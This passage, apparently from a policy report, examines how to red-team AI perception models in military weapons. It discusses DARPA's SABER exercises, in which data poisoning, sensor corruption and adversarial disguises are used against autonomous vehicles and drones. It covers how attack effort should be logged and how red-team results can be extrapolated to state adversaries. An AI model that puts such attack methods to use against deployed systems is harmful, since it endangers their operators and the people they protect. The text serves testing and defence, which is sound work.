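Suppose a single agent reports that the enemy has recovered an intact munition and read its entire memory. To protect the agent, the intelligence agencies tell only a dozen people. The planners are not among them, so they write a scope in which the enemy has read only part of the memory, and the red team fails to defeat the munition. The team followed its instructions, but they described an enemy who knew less than the real one. Nobody will notice the error unless one of the dozen reads the test report.

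DoD has tried to widen access. Its 2024 instruction requires DIA to work with the Director of National Intelligence and the office that oversees special access programs to make sure cyber red teams get the information they need. These programs restrict information more tightly than ordinary secrecy rules do. Even so, a team's chief may not be free to pass on everything DIA sends. The problem is likely to be worse for an AI red team, because some of the best machine-learning researchers have no security clearance and a few could not get one.

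Another remedy is to have intelligence staff work with the red team. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E combined intelligence specialists and red teams into a single opposing force for several major exercises, and reported that this and related changes made the exercises more realistic. DOT&E was judging its own program, but the claim is plausible, because a specialist who sees the team preparing an attack the enemy would never use can redirect the team without explaining why. A clever team may still guess the reason.

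Bastian's plan for SABER used "tear lines" to separate classified and controlled unclassified material from the rest of the work. Outside researchers can then develop techniques without learning which weapon or enemy the techniques are for. But they may spend months on a method that works against ordinary cameras when the weapon detects targets by their heat. DOT&E has asked for shared digital workspaces at every necessary classification level, and says that parts of the Pentagon have begun building them.

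Surrogates can help too, because a tester can use a net without knowing how analysts learned what it does to heat. Testing a range of values is better still. If the munition's testers try nets at 1, 2 and 3 degrees, they don't need to know which figure the most secret report supports, and someone who has read it can pick out the matching result afterwards. The same approach would have helped with the agent's report, if the planners had run the attack once with part of the memory and again with all of it.

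This works only for things the planners thought to vary. If the secret report describes a method that nobody on the team has considered, the agencies have to either let at least one member read the report or accept that the test will not cover the method. If they accept the omission, someone with the right clearance should record it in a classified annex to the scope, so that the officials who decide on the purchase can find it.

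## Running the red-team campaign and recording its effort

The example munition's red team has eight weeks, which is long by military standards. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2023 report that ordinary exercises and tests last one to two weeks. It found that longer campaigns gave red teams time for stealthier reconnaissance and helped them find subtler and more pervasive weaknesses. A weapon that survives a short attack may therefore have been tested only for its obvious faults. The buyer needs to know how much work went into a failed attack to judge what the failure means.

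### How long red teams get

To overcome the limits of short events, DOT&E runs Persistent Cyber Operations, in which red teams stay on military networks for much longer. They move from one system to the next, as a foreign intelligence service would, and then hand their access to the red team that plays the enemy in a major exercise. In one fiscal 2023 mission, which lasted about six months, three red teams worked in several theaters to support two linked exercises and used intelligence about real threats to pick specific targets.

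DOT&E did not give the teams' sizes. If each had five people (an invented figure) working full time, the mission took 390 person-weeks. A five-person team at an ordinary event would use 5 to 10 person-weeks, and the example munition's team has 40.

DOT&E still uses this approach, now under the name Persistent Cyberspace Operations. Its fiscal 2025 report lists six campaigns, one for the Air Force and five for the commands that run US operations around the world. DOT&E describes the campaigns as long but does not give their durations, so the earlier mission's six months is still the best public figure. The same program supported 66 other events that year, including exercises, tabletop discussions and attempts to get into secure buildings.

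A long campaign of this kind would help with only part of the munition's test. If the contractor agreed, a red team could probe its network for months while the staff kept working, which would suit an attack on the training pipeline. A camouflage net is harder to test for that long, because the work takes a vehicle, an aircraft and a range that others also use. Work on a computed disguise falls in between, because researchers can do most of it at their desks. The program could therefore spend some of its 40 person-weeks on a smaller team that works for longer. Two people working for 20 weeks would have more time to wait for printed fabric and to think about why a design had failed, but they would cover fewer specialties than five people working for eight weeks.

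### Too few red teams

Even a program with enough money may be unable to get a red team for long. Breaking Defense (2022) reported DOT&E's finding that cyber red teams were stretched too thin. In its fiscal 2023 report, DOT&E attributed the loss of experienced operators partly to ever-increasing demand for their work and said the teams could not match private-sector salaries. Two years later, it was still asking for more resources for the teams.

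DOT&E also observed in fiscal 2025 that red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there, which may reflect better defences. But a team with two weeks could spend nine days getting in and have only five left to attack the AI. A report that the model withstood the attacks would then be misleading, because the team had little time to attack it. Planners can avoid this by giving the team access after a fixed number of days and recording that they did so.

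Red teams experienced in attacking AI are probably scarcer still. Only one of the 72 events in DOT&E's fiscal 2025 list appears under AI and machine learning. Much of the office's other AI work that year was preparation. It hosted three working groups on assessment methods and the tools that counter-AI red teams would need. In October 2024 it also took part in a Navy center event that paired AI-enabled attack and defence.

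DOT&E, which oversees the tests, has also shrunk, though the cuts did not apply to the red teams. According to Breaking Defense, it lost nearly 100 civilian posts, and some of the remaining staff now cover more programs or work outside their expertise. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that DOT&E staffed its new cyber and space units faster than most of the office, so oversight of cyber red teams may suffer less than other oversight. But DOT&E also lost its senior deputy directors, whose standing with the services was roughly that of a two-star general. Their absence could matter when a service wants a two-week test and DOT&E wants a longer one.

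### DARPA's SABER exercises

SABER, Bastian's program, could eventually provide much better evidence of what a red team can do to battlefield AI in a given time. Its solicitation sets out a 24-month schedule with two nine-month exercises, each with experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle as it drives to a set point. In the second, it tries to make a small rotary-wing drone fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. The drone is closer to the example munition because it will probably carry only optical and thermal sensors.

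Each experiment will last at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The eight experiments will therefore take about eight weeks in the field. This is as long as the munition's whole campaign, but SABER's contractors also have months between experiments to develop new methods.

The red team has to gain its own access to the system. The solicitation rules out giving it passwords, installing backdoors for it in advance, or handing over the model's parameters before an attack. In the FAQ, however, DARPA says it will experiment with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which presumably gives the attacker even less access than black-box. White-box access is hard to reconcile with the solicitation unless the team steals the parameters or receives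 them for separate trials. The solicitation takes precedence if the two conflict. DARPA also plans to vary how much the team knows and measure the effect. The results would help anyone estimate what a state could do, since access can partly substitute for time.

The attacks must work through the AI. The team may corrupt the vehicle's sensor data or alter its model, but interfering directly with the steering does not count, because that would also work on a vehicle with no AI. DARPA does not guarantee that the vehicle's developers will use training data the team has poisoned. This is realistic, since a real spy would have no guarantee either, but it makes failures harder to interpret. The team should record whether a poisoning attack failed because it didn't affect the model or because nobody trained on the poisoned data.

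In the first experiment of each exercise, the team uses only existing tools. It adds newly developed tools in the other three, and DARPA will look for an improvement over the first. An improvement would not prove that the new tools were responsible, because by month 9 the team will also have had plenty of practice against the same system. The distinction matters less for estimating what a state could do, since a state laboratory that worked on a weapon for years would gain both tools and practice. By then the system's developers will also have received feedback that they might act on, so someone has to record every change to the vehicle or drone. Otherwise, a better defence could hide the red team's progress.

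DARPA planned to start the program in November 2025, but at least some contracts came later. A notice for Bastian's program lists an award of about $4.7 million dated February 1, 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The defence contractor BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*.

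If the 24 months began in February, the first exercise started in June 2026 and the second will end in November 2027. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. DARPA may never release much, because it expects contractors to need its permission before they publish anything about the program.

### How SABER scores a red team

DARPA combines the damage an attack does with its time and cost in a single score:

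*R* = 1 / (*θP* × *P* + *θT* × *T* + *θC* × *C*).

*P* is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under attack. If a vehicle that usually averages 20 km/h slows to 12, *P* is 0.6. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The three weights, written *θ*, add to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the operation. An attacker wants *P*, *T* and *C* to be low, so *R* rises as attacks improve.

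In an invented example, the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. In the first experiment, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed and the attack takes the maximum time and money, so *R* is 1 / (0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 1.11. In a later experiment, *P* falls to 0.6, *T* to 0.8 and *C* to 0.9, so *R* is 1 / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.225), or 1.38, a rise of 24%. DARPA expects *R* to exceed its first value by 10% in month 3, 20% in month 6 and 40% in month 9, so this result would meet the month 6 target but not the month 9 target.

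A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the attack does more damage. If the team halved the time and cost of its first attack, *R* would rise by 38%, to 1.54, though the attack would slow the vehicle no more than before. An attack that did nothing, took no time and cost nothing would score 2, the same as one that stopped the vehicle completely at the maximum time and cost. DARPA says it designed the score to bring out trade-offs between possible attacks, which is reasonable for a program that develops tools, but someone deciding whether to buy a weapon needs to see *P* by itself.

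Bastian's March 2025 slides for prospective bidders confusingly describe 1/*R* as a "proxy measure for operational security risk". In the example, 1/*R* falls from 0.9 to 0.725 as the attack improves, so by this measure the vehicle would seem safer because its attackers had become more effective. The solicitation does not describe 1/*R* this way. *R* itself would be a better proxy, since attacks that are quick, cheap and damaging pose more risk, but it would still have the problem with harmless attacks.

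The slides also calculate *P* for the drone by dividing its failure rate under attack by its success rate without an attack. This can't be right, as the example munition shows. It labels 98% of undisguised launchers correctly, but only 60% when the launchers use a disguise that works 40% of the time, so *P* should be 0.60/0.98, or 0.61. If the disguise works 80% of the time, *P* should fall to 0.20. With the failure rate on top, *P* would instead rise from 0.41 to 0.82, and the better disguise would get the worse score. The solicitation makes more sense because it divides performance under attack by performance without it, and it gives the red team's aim as reducing the drone's success rate. The slides probably just list the failure rate because the red team wants to increase it.

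SABER's scores will also be hard to use for estimating what a state could do, because *T* and *C* have no units. A *T* of 0.8 might mean four days or four months, depending on how DARPA scales it. DARPA will choose the scaling after the first experiment of each exercise, and the weights may change between exercises. DARPA does plan to measure the computing power the red team uses, and says research and development costs will affect the score. If DARPA published the original hours and dollars alongside *R*, other test planners could compare them with their own.

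### What to log for each attack

DOT&E has been trying to improve red teams' records for a different purpose, to give military commands more detailed feedback about their weaknesses. In fiscal 2025 it worked with the teams that try to get into secure buildings so that they would document all their reconnaissance, each day's physical access and every system they reached. These records show how a team got in, but they may not include how many hours the work took.

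The munition's red team should record both. It spends its first six weeks imitating the enemy and its last two on the free attack. The invented log entry below covers the computed disguise, which the team worked on during the first six weeks.

| What to record | Entry for the computed disguise |
|---|---|
| Target | Production-standard munition with version 3 of the perception model |
| People and hours | Two machine-learning researchers, 440 hours. Infrared engineer, 80 hours. Camouflage specialist, 40 hours. Total 560 hours, or 14 person-weeks. |
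| Earlier work used | One published attack tool. One researcher had spent a year on similar disguises. |
| Computing | 6,000 processor-hours, with the type of processor |
| Money | $60,000 for computing, fabric and printing |
| Attempts | 9,000 designs against the team's own copy of the model. 12 printed designs against the real munition, with 100 views of each. |
| Access | Munition hardware from day 1. Part of its memory from day 8. |
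| First success | First design to beat the ordinary error rate: week 2, after 120 hours. Goal of 54%: not reached after 560 hours. |
| Best result so far | 10% after 5 person-weeks, 20% after 8, 25% after 11, 30% after 14 |
| Failures | Three designs failed because the fabric was too shiny. The other eight that fell short of the best were too weak from most angles. |
| Lost time | Two days of rain, not counted in the hours |
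| Reason for stopping | The time ran out. |

The team should log hours for each person, since "a team of five for six weeks" would hide that two people did most of the work on this attack. It should also list earlier work that the attack relied on. In SABER, for instance, a contractor might spend months developing a better way to print a disguise and then use it in a seven-day experiment. Counting only the seven days would greatly underestimate the effort. A researcher's earlier experience is harder to put in hours, but the team can at least describe it in a sentence.

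Software may do some of the work too. Bastian wants SABER to produce an AI agent that recommends which attacks a red team should use, and DOT&E wants red teams to have AI-enhanced tools. If an agent tried 9,000 designs overnight, the researchers' hours would be a poor measure of how much searching was done. The team should therefore record which AI model it used and how much computing the model needed.

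The red team should count attempts against the copy separately from attempts against the real munition, because an enemy could try far more designs on a copy. If the red team had needed 1,000 printed designs to find one that worked, an enemy might never get the chance to try that many.

"First success" needs a definition before the test starts. The munition mislabels 2% of undisguised launchers, so it will probably make a mistake or two in 100 views even if the disguise has no effect. The first mislabelled launcher might therefore be an ordinary error. It is safer to record when a design first caused errors at a rate clearly above 2%, and separately when a design first reached the goal in the scope.

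If no design reached the goal, the entry should give the effort spent, as in "not reached after 560 hours", because "failed" or "not possible" would lose information that an analyst needs later. For the same reason, the team should record its best result at several points during the campaign. Suppose a second team had reached 30% after 5 person-weeks and then made no progress for the next 9. Both teams would report the same final result, but the first was still improving when it ran out of time and the second seemed to be stuck, so more time would probably have helped the first team more. Fitting a curve to the results also requires these intermediate figures.

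The team should report each success rate with the number of views behind it. The final design fooled the munition in 30 of 100 views, so its true rate is probably between 21% and 40%, well below the goal of 54%. With 6 successes in 20 views, the rate would still be 30%, but the likely range would be about 12% to 54%, and the team could not be confident that the design had missed the goal. Even 100 views may provide less evidence than expected if they all come from one sunny afternoon, so the log should include the weather and the time of day.

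Teams tend to forget failed designs or leave them out of the log, because listing them is dull and slightly embarrassing. But failures account for most of the effort, and if the log included only the best of the 12 printed designs, a reader might think the team got it right the first time. The log should also give the reason for each failure, because an enemy might be able to fix some more easily than others. Better fabric might solve the problem with shine, whereas a pattern that works from only one angle may be harder to fix. Time lost to rain or a broken aircraft shouldn't count as effort spent attacking the munition, but the log should still mention it to explain why six weeks on the calendar produced less than six weeks of work.

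The reason an attack stopped may be the easiest entry to fill in and also the easiest to forget. A team might run out of time or ideas, or a safety officer might stop the test. DOT&E lists safety restrictions and systems that were off-limits to cyber testing among the limitations it found in fiscal 2025. If a safety rule ended an attack after two days, the result is very weak evidence that the munition can resist that attack.

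Someone should fill in the log every day, because people forget how they spent their time weeks earlier. A test-agency observer could do it, which would save the red team some time and make it harder for anyone to alter the record afterwards to make it look better. The complete log would help an adversary defeat the munition, so it will be highly classified. If the observer records the hours, attempts and dates in a separate file from the designs, the agency may be able to share that file with analysts who don't need to know how the disguise works.

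## How much more effort a state can apply, and what makes up for part of it

According to its log, the example munition's red team spent 14 person-weeks and $60,000 on a computed disguise and printed 12 designs, but fell short of its goal. A state laboratory working on the same disguise would have more time, people and money, and fewer rules. But it might have less access to the munition, and so fewer chances to test whether a disguise works.

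The difference in time is the easiest to document. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed cyber tests of weapons under development. Defence officials told the auditors that most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas a determined adversary could spend months or years. One test team had only 41 hours with its system because outside factors cut the test short.

With more people and money, a state can cover more specialties and keep working after more failures. The munition's team has one infrared engineer, so its work on heat stops if that engineer falls ill. A state can hire ten, and it can use its own aircraft and test range instead of waiting to use someone else's.

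The red team usually starts with better knowledge of the target, because it can ask for the model and the contractor's documents. A state has to steal or reconstruct what it needs, but it may do this well. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* describes past breaches of contractors on several major programs, which exposed extensive information that adversaries could use to degrade key systems. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that such thefts can save an adversary years of work on countermeasures. Thieves had also learned how US forces use their systems, including which steps are automatic and which a person controls, which a laboratory could not easily work out from a recovered dud.

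A state can try as many designs as it likes on its own copy of the perception model. But it may get fewer attempts against a real munition than the red team does, because it has to recover one first.

Red teams also work under rules that don't bind an enemy. GAO found that one weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. DOT&E complained that most exercises and tests did not let red teams cause major cyber effects, and said it had been reporting this lack of realism for more than a decade. For the example munition, the red team may alter up to 1% of the training pictures in a copy of the pipeline, while a foreign intelligence service could blackmail someone who labels the pictures in the real pipeline.

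### Published scales of attackers

The Defense Science Board sorted cyber attackers into six tiers by skill and resources. Tier I attackers run malicious code that other people wrote, and Tier II attackers can write their own, but both rely on weaknesses that are already public. Attackers in Tiers III and IV discover new weaknesses, and those in Tier IV work in larger, better organised teams. Tier V states create weaknesses, for example by tampering with a product during its design or delivery. Tier VI states can combine all this with spies and the rest of their military and intelligence services, and can run many of these operations at once. The Board assumed that attackers in the top two tiers could spend billions of dollars and several years, and counted only a few countries among them, including the United States, China and Russia.

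The Board wrote these tiers for cyberattacks, so they fit the munition only roughly. Searching for a computed disguise resembles the work of Tiers III and IV, while planting a backdoor in the training data resembles that of Tier V. The munition's test scope allots 14 person-weeks to the disguise and 6 to the backdoor, so the test is weakest against the kind of attack that only the strongest adversaries can carry out. However, the Board expected states to use the simplest method that works, partly to avoid exposing their best ones, so even a Tier VI state may just hang up a net.

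DoD's own scale, which GAO reproduced, has four levels: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. A moderate attacker can write customised malware and get into relatively isolated networks. An advanced one runs long, complex operations, draws on several sources of intelligence, and may study the target system in detail. The scale gives no staff or budget figures for any level, so a tester can't use it to calculate how far a red team falls short.

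In 2024, RAND published a scale that does include numbers, to help companies protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale's five levels, called operational capacities (OC), to the theft of AI research ideas. The last column below shows people multiplied by time, assuming that "several months" means three to six and that an operation at the top level lasts three years.

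| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | About 1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | A few |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 130 to 260 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100 | One year | $10 million | 5,200 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 156,000 |

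The numbers don't include some of a state's advantages. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 also have infrastructure built for earlier operations, legal cover, and access to intercepted communications. The specialists at OC5 are years ahead of published research, so a week of their work may achieve more than a week of the red team's.

The scale also assumes that people, skill and money increase together. RAND acknowledged that this was a simplification. The assumption may not hold for the example munition, because a state could have a thousand specialists but no munition to study. The experts RAND consulted agreed less about attackers at the top two levels than about the others. Those two levels matter most to someone buying a weapon for use against a peer state.

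### What GAO and DOT&E have said about the gap

GAO reported that nearly all the major programs DoD put through operational tests between 2012 and 2017 had cyber weaknesses that could endanger their missions. Two testers got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Either a red team or a state could break a weapon that fails this easily, so the gap between them matters mainly for weapons that survive red-team tests.

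Program offices may have read too much into a weapon surviving a test. The tests in the reports GAO reviewed mostly simulated nascent to moderate attackers, and the teams looked for the easiest way in rather than for every weakness. They generally did not test specialised parts such as industrial control systems. GAO concluded that DoD probably did not know the full extent of its weapons' vulnerabilities.

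One test official told GAO that the time it takes to break into a system is not a useful measure of its security, because an adversary with months or years would not care whether it took hours or days. Likewise, whether the munition's log shows a disguise first succeeding after 120 hours or 240 makes little difference against an enemy with three years. Whether the team was still improving at the end, which the log also records, matters more.

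In fiscal 2018, DOT&E found that a gap between the Pentagon's red teams and advanced attackers "continues to exist", according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. A year later, DOT&E called it a "widening gap" and warned that tests without a fully representative threat could create false confidence. Most red teams worked at the moderate level or below, and none could routinely match an advanced state. Several certified teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively. The office monitored more than 60 tests of 36 programs that year, and in most of those tests the simulated attacks were much more limited than an advanced adversary's would be.

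DOT&E gave no figures for the size of the gap in either year, so "widening" was a judgment. The office was also asking for more money at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the problem. But an office that oversees tests has little to gain from saying they are too easy, so the warning deserves some weight.

The office has since made similar points in milder terms. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E wrote that persistent shortages of people and resources limited its ability to test against red teams imitating states. In fiscal 2023, it said it needed more red-team resources to imitate increasingly advanced threats. In its fiscal 2025 account, it repeated its request for more trained teams and planned to study how recent cuts had affected the testing workforce. Defense News reported that those cuts eliminated the DOT&E directorate that handled strategy, policy and emerging technologies.

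All these statements are about cyber red teams. The gap may well be smaller for nets and decoys, which take little specialist skill to imitate. It is probably at least as large for computed disguises, because teams that can attack AI are newer and rarer than cyber red teams.

### A Soviet operation that lasted eight years

The Defense Science Board used a Cold War case, which the Americans called Project GUNMAN, to illustrate what a top-tier state can do. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen bugged IBM typewriters ended up in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Soviet engineers had replaced a bar inside each machine with one that looked the same but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post.

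The Americans found out only because a friendly intelligence service warned them. Even then, recovering the machines and finding the device took several months. About 25 engineers from the National Security Agency worked on the search six days a week, using X-rays. A team that size would use up the 24 person-weeks allotted to a fairly generous red-team test in about five days. The Soviet Union was known for hiding microphones, so the Americans had assumed it would use only audio devices. Test planners who expect an enemy to use only nets could make the same mistake.

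Typewriters are very different from neural networks, and the Board did not say how many people worked on the Soviet side, so the case is a better benchmark for a state's patience than for its effort. It is most relevant to the munition's training pipeline, where a state could also tamper with something before delivery and leave it in place for years. The Board thought a modern version, using an altered computer chip, was very feasible.

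### The 650-to-1 ratio

Suppose a weapon like the example munition gets a red team of eight people for three weeks, which is closer to the tests GAO described than the munition's own eight-week campaign. The team spends 8 × 3, or 24 person-weeks. Suppose also that a peer state assigns 100 people to defeat the weapon for three years. It spends 100 × 3 × 52, or 15,600 person-weeks. The state applies 650 times as much effort. (All these numbers are invented.)

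The state in this example falls between OC4 and OC5 on RAND's scale. It uses three times the person-weeks of an OC4 operation and a tenth of those in a three-year OC5 operation. The ratio would be about 217 if the adversary ran the OC4 operation instead, and 6,500 if it ran the OC5 operation. The choice of adversary therefore changes the ratio far more than any likely error in counting the red team's hours.

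The calculation slightly overstates the state's effort because it leaves out holidays. At 46 working weeks a year, the ratio would be 575. It also counts every person-week equally, although a group of 100 spends much of its time on management, security and meetings, and some of its members will try the same idea twice. For the munition's actual campaign of 40 person-weeks, the ratio would be 390.

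A ratio of 650 describes only what each side puts in. It does not mean that the state is 650 times as likely to succeed, or that its disguise would work 650 times as well.

### Giving the red team the model

A state may spend much of its time finding out how the weapon works. It has to recover a dud and read its memory, recruit a spy, or break into the contractor's network, and then build and check a copy of the perception model. The red team can skip all of this if the program gives it the model. If this work took a third of the state's 15,600 person-weeks, full access would spare the red team 5,200 person-weeks of effort. The state's remaining 10,400 person-weeks would still be about 433 times the red team's 24.

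This saves a lot of effort and requires almost nothing from the program, but most of the gap remains. Someone still has to invent a disguise that a crew can fit in 30 minutes and that works from most angles. In the munition's log, three printed designs failed because the fabric was too shiny. Knowing the model's parameters would not have fixed that, though it might have helped with the designs that were too weak from most angles.

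Program offices sometimes object to this kind of access. Officials from one program told GAO that testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected the complaint. They said that adversaries do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the access helps a team imitate moderate to advanced attackers.

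The testers' reply is convincing if the state could plausibly get the same information before or during a war, and weaker if it never could, because the access then does not stand in for any work the state could do. For the example munition, a program could reasonably let the team study the model's architecture on the first day, because an enemy with a recovered dud might work it out in a year. Giving the team the training pictures would be harder to justify unless counterintelligence staff thought someone could steal them.

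### Longer campaigns and reused attacks

Lengthening the campaign reduces the ratio more than access to the model does. Eight people working for 26 weeks, about as long as DOT&E's six-month mission in fiscal 2023, would put in 208 person-weeks. If they also had full access to the model, the ratio would be 50. By fiscal 2019, DOT&E's persistent operations had uncovered critical, previously undetected weaknesses.

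A red team can also reuse attacks from other programs. Suppose two earlier programs ran campaigns of 208 person-weeks each, and half of that work is useful against the munition. This adds 208 person-weeks to the team's own 208, for a total of 416, and the ratio falls to 25. The US Army may be moving toward this kind of reuse. According to HigherGov, a site that tracks government spending, one Army program is developing "Threat Counter Artificial Intelligence" capabilities to test emerging AI in the Army and DoD. This shows that the Army intends to build common tools, but not that they exist yet.

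States reuse their work too. RAND pointed out that a state that already has tools and infrastructure spends much less on each additional attack than it would on developing one from scratch. If the state in the example also reused 10,400 person-weeks of earlier work, the ratio would go back up to 50.

| Change, each added to the ones above | Red team's person-weeks | State's person-weeks | Ratio |
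|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people for three weeks | 24 | 15,600 | 650 |
| Red team gets full access to the model | 24 | 10,400 | 433 |
| Campaign lasts 26 weeks | 208 | 10,400 | 50 |
| Red team reuses earlier attacks | 416 | 10,400 | 25 |
| State reuses earlier attacks too | 416 | 20,800 | 50 |

A drawback of reuse is that contractors will learn which attacks are in the common collection and train their models to resist them. A weapon could then pass the test easily and still be vulnerable to a new attack, so a team should spend only part of its time on old ones.

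### AI agents as red-team labour

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, could do much of a red team's searching. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E thought combining human judgment with automation and AI was the most promising near-term way to meet the demand for cyber testing. Agents have since become far more capable.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent working with one researcher finds a serious weakness in a published design for digital signatures. The search takes 60 hours and costs $100,000 in computing. Human experts had already reviewed the design for two years without finding the weakness. (All these details are invented.)

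Sixty hours would fit easily into a three-week campaign. If agents could do this, a failed attack by people working alone would be weaker evidence that a system is secure.

A signature design, however, would be an unusually suitable target because it is public and purely mathematical, so an agent could do all the work on a computer. An agent with the munition's perception model could search for disguises in much the same way, but the team would still have to print the fabric, fly the aircraft and wait for the rain to stop. If those tasks took up a fifth of the team's time, even an agent that did everything else instantly would make the team only five times as fast.

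With agents, a team can buy part of the effort as computing. This may help the red team, since a program can add money to a three-week test more easily than it can add experienced people. But the munition's team spent only $60,000 on computing, fabric and printing together, less than the cost of the hypothetical $100,000 search. An OC4 budget of $10 million could pay for a hundred such searches if the state spent it on nothing else.

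States have agents too. According to a statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-163*, near-peer competitors such as China are investing heavily in AI to make their cyber forces more capable. If agents multiplied both sides' work by five, the ratio between them would not change. An American red team could gain an advantage by using a better model, perhaps one that its developer had not yet released. That advantage might last some months, but the weapon will be in service for many years. An enemy preparing for a war in 2035 can use much better agents than those available to a red team that tests the munition in 2029.

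### What a state may lack

The ratio also leaves out several reasons why much of a state's effort might be wasted. The most basic is that the state may not have the model it is trying to defeat. It might recover only munitions too badly damaged to read, or build its copy from an old version. A disguise that works well on a poor copy may fail against the real model, and a hundred people could spend a year improving the disguise without finding that out.

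Even a state with a good copy may be unable to test its disguises as thoroughly as the red team, which tested each of its 12 printed designs 100 times against a real munition. A state with one working munition could test disguises on a bench, but it might not be able to reproduce the munition's flight, and it would lose its only munition if something broke. A state with no working munition might have to equip its launchers with an untested disguise and find out in battle whether it works.

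Retraining can also make some of the state's earlier work useless. Suppose the contractor issues a new version of the model each year, and each version makes half of the state's accumulated work useless. The state adds 5,200 person-weeks a year. At the end of the third year, it has 9,100 useful person-weeks: 5,200 from that year, 2,600 from the year before and 1,300 from the first. The ratio to the red team's 24 person-weeks is then about 379 instead of 650. More years would help the state very little, because its useful total would never exceed 10,400 person-weeks, or two years' work.

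That limit depends heavily on how much work remains useful after each new version. If only a tenth became useless each year, the useful total could eventually approach 52,000 person-weeks, or ten years' work. The staff would also keep their skill and their knowledge of what had failed. To estimate how much work a state would lose, the red team can try its own old disguises on each new version.

Retraining protects only the munitions that receive the new model. One program whose officials spoke to GAO was supposed to install software fixes within 21 days of release, although fully testing a fix could take months. Some deployed weapons could receive updates only when they returned to particular locations. If the example munition had the same problem, an enemy could keep using an old disguise against munitions that still had the old model.

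Finally, the state has other weapons to worry about. On RAND's scale, the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of top priorities. If the 100 people in the example split their time evenly among 20 American weapons, each weapon would get 780 person-weeks over three years, and the ratio for the munition would fall from 650 to 32.5. The munition's owner can't rely on this, though, because the enemy may put all 100 people on the munition if that is the weapon that worries it most.

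## Extrapolating from weeks of red teaming to years of state effort

If a red team fools a weapon in three weeks, a state could probably fool it too. The buyer also wants to know what other weaknesses the state would find with about 650 times as much effort. Analysts have several ways to estimate this, but each assumes something about how the number of weaknesses found grows with effort, and three weeks of testing provide little evidence about which assumption is right.

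Suppose the eight-person team from the 650-to-1 calculation has found three distinct working attacks on the example munition after week 1 and six after week 3. (These numbers are invented.) An attack counts as working if it makes the munition mislabel launchers clearly more often than the usual 2%. None of the six pushes the munition past its 15% limit. The state's 15,600 person-weeks equal 1,950 team-weeks for a team of eight.

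### Three curves through the same two points

The obvious approach is to draw a curve through the team's two results and extend it to week 1,950. In the formulas below, *t* is the number of team-weeks and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Curve | Attacks found after *t* team-weeks | Week 2 | Week 6 | Week 26 | Week 1,950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 7.85 × (1 − 0.618^*t*) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
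| Logarithmic | 3 + 2.73 × ln *t* | 5 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Power law | 3 × *t*^0.631 | 5 | 9 | 23 | 357 |

The saturating curve assumes that the munition has a fixed number of weaknesses and that the team finds about 38% of the remaining ones each week. The other two curves assume that the team never runs out of weaknesses to find. Between week 1 and week 3, the team's total effort tripled and its total number of attacks rose from three to six. Each further tripling adds three attacks on the logarithmic curve and doubles the total on the power law. Reaching the state's effort takes almost six more triplings, so the logarithmic curve gives about 24 attacks and the power law about 357.

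All three curves fit the data exactly, but this is not evidence for any of them, because anyone can make a curve with two adjustable numbers pass through two points. Counting more often would hardly help, since all three curves predict about five attacks at week 2. Even a tester who was sure that the total must level off could not tell where. The curve 12*t*/(*t* + 3) also passes through both points, but it levels off at 12 attacks instead of 8.

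The forecast is also sensitive to how the team counts attacks. If a referee decided that two of the six were the same attack in different colours, the count would fall to five, and the power law would predict about 102 attacks instead of 357. With seven attacks at week 3, it would predict more than 1,000. The saturating curve's prediction would change much less, from about 6 to 12.

The total matters because the state needs only one attack that is good enough. Suppose each attack beyond the team's six has a 1% chance of pushing the munition past its limit. Under the saturating curve, the state would find two more attacks and have a 2% chance of success. Under the logarithmic curve, it would find 18 more and have about a 17% chance. Under the power law, it would find 351 more and have about a 97% chance. Whether the military should buy the munition could therefore depend on which curve is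 right, and the team's results aren't enough to determine that.

A tester may still have reasons to prefer one curve, depending on what the team counts as a "distinct" attack as well as on the munition. Kinds of attack probably run out sooner than individual designs, because there are only so many ways to change how a launcher looks to a sensor but endless patterns to print on a sheet. A team that counts kinds should therefore expect its total to level off sooner than one that counts designs.

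### Counting repeats

The team can learn more by recording how often it finds the same attack again. If nearly every success is a repeat, the team has probably found most of what its method can find. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this idea to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. He treated each kind of result as a species and borrowed the statistics ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen.

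The central formula is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes. Applied to a red team's successes, it is

chance that the next success is a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

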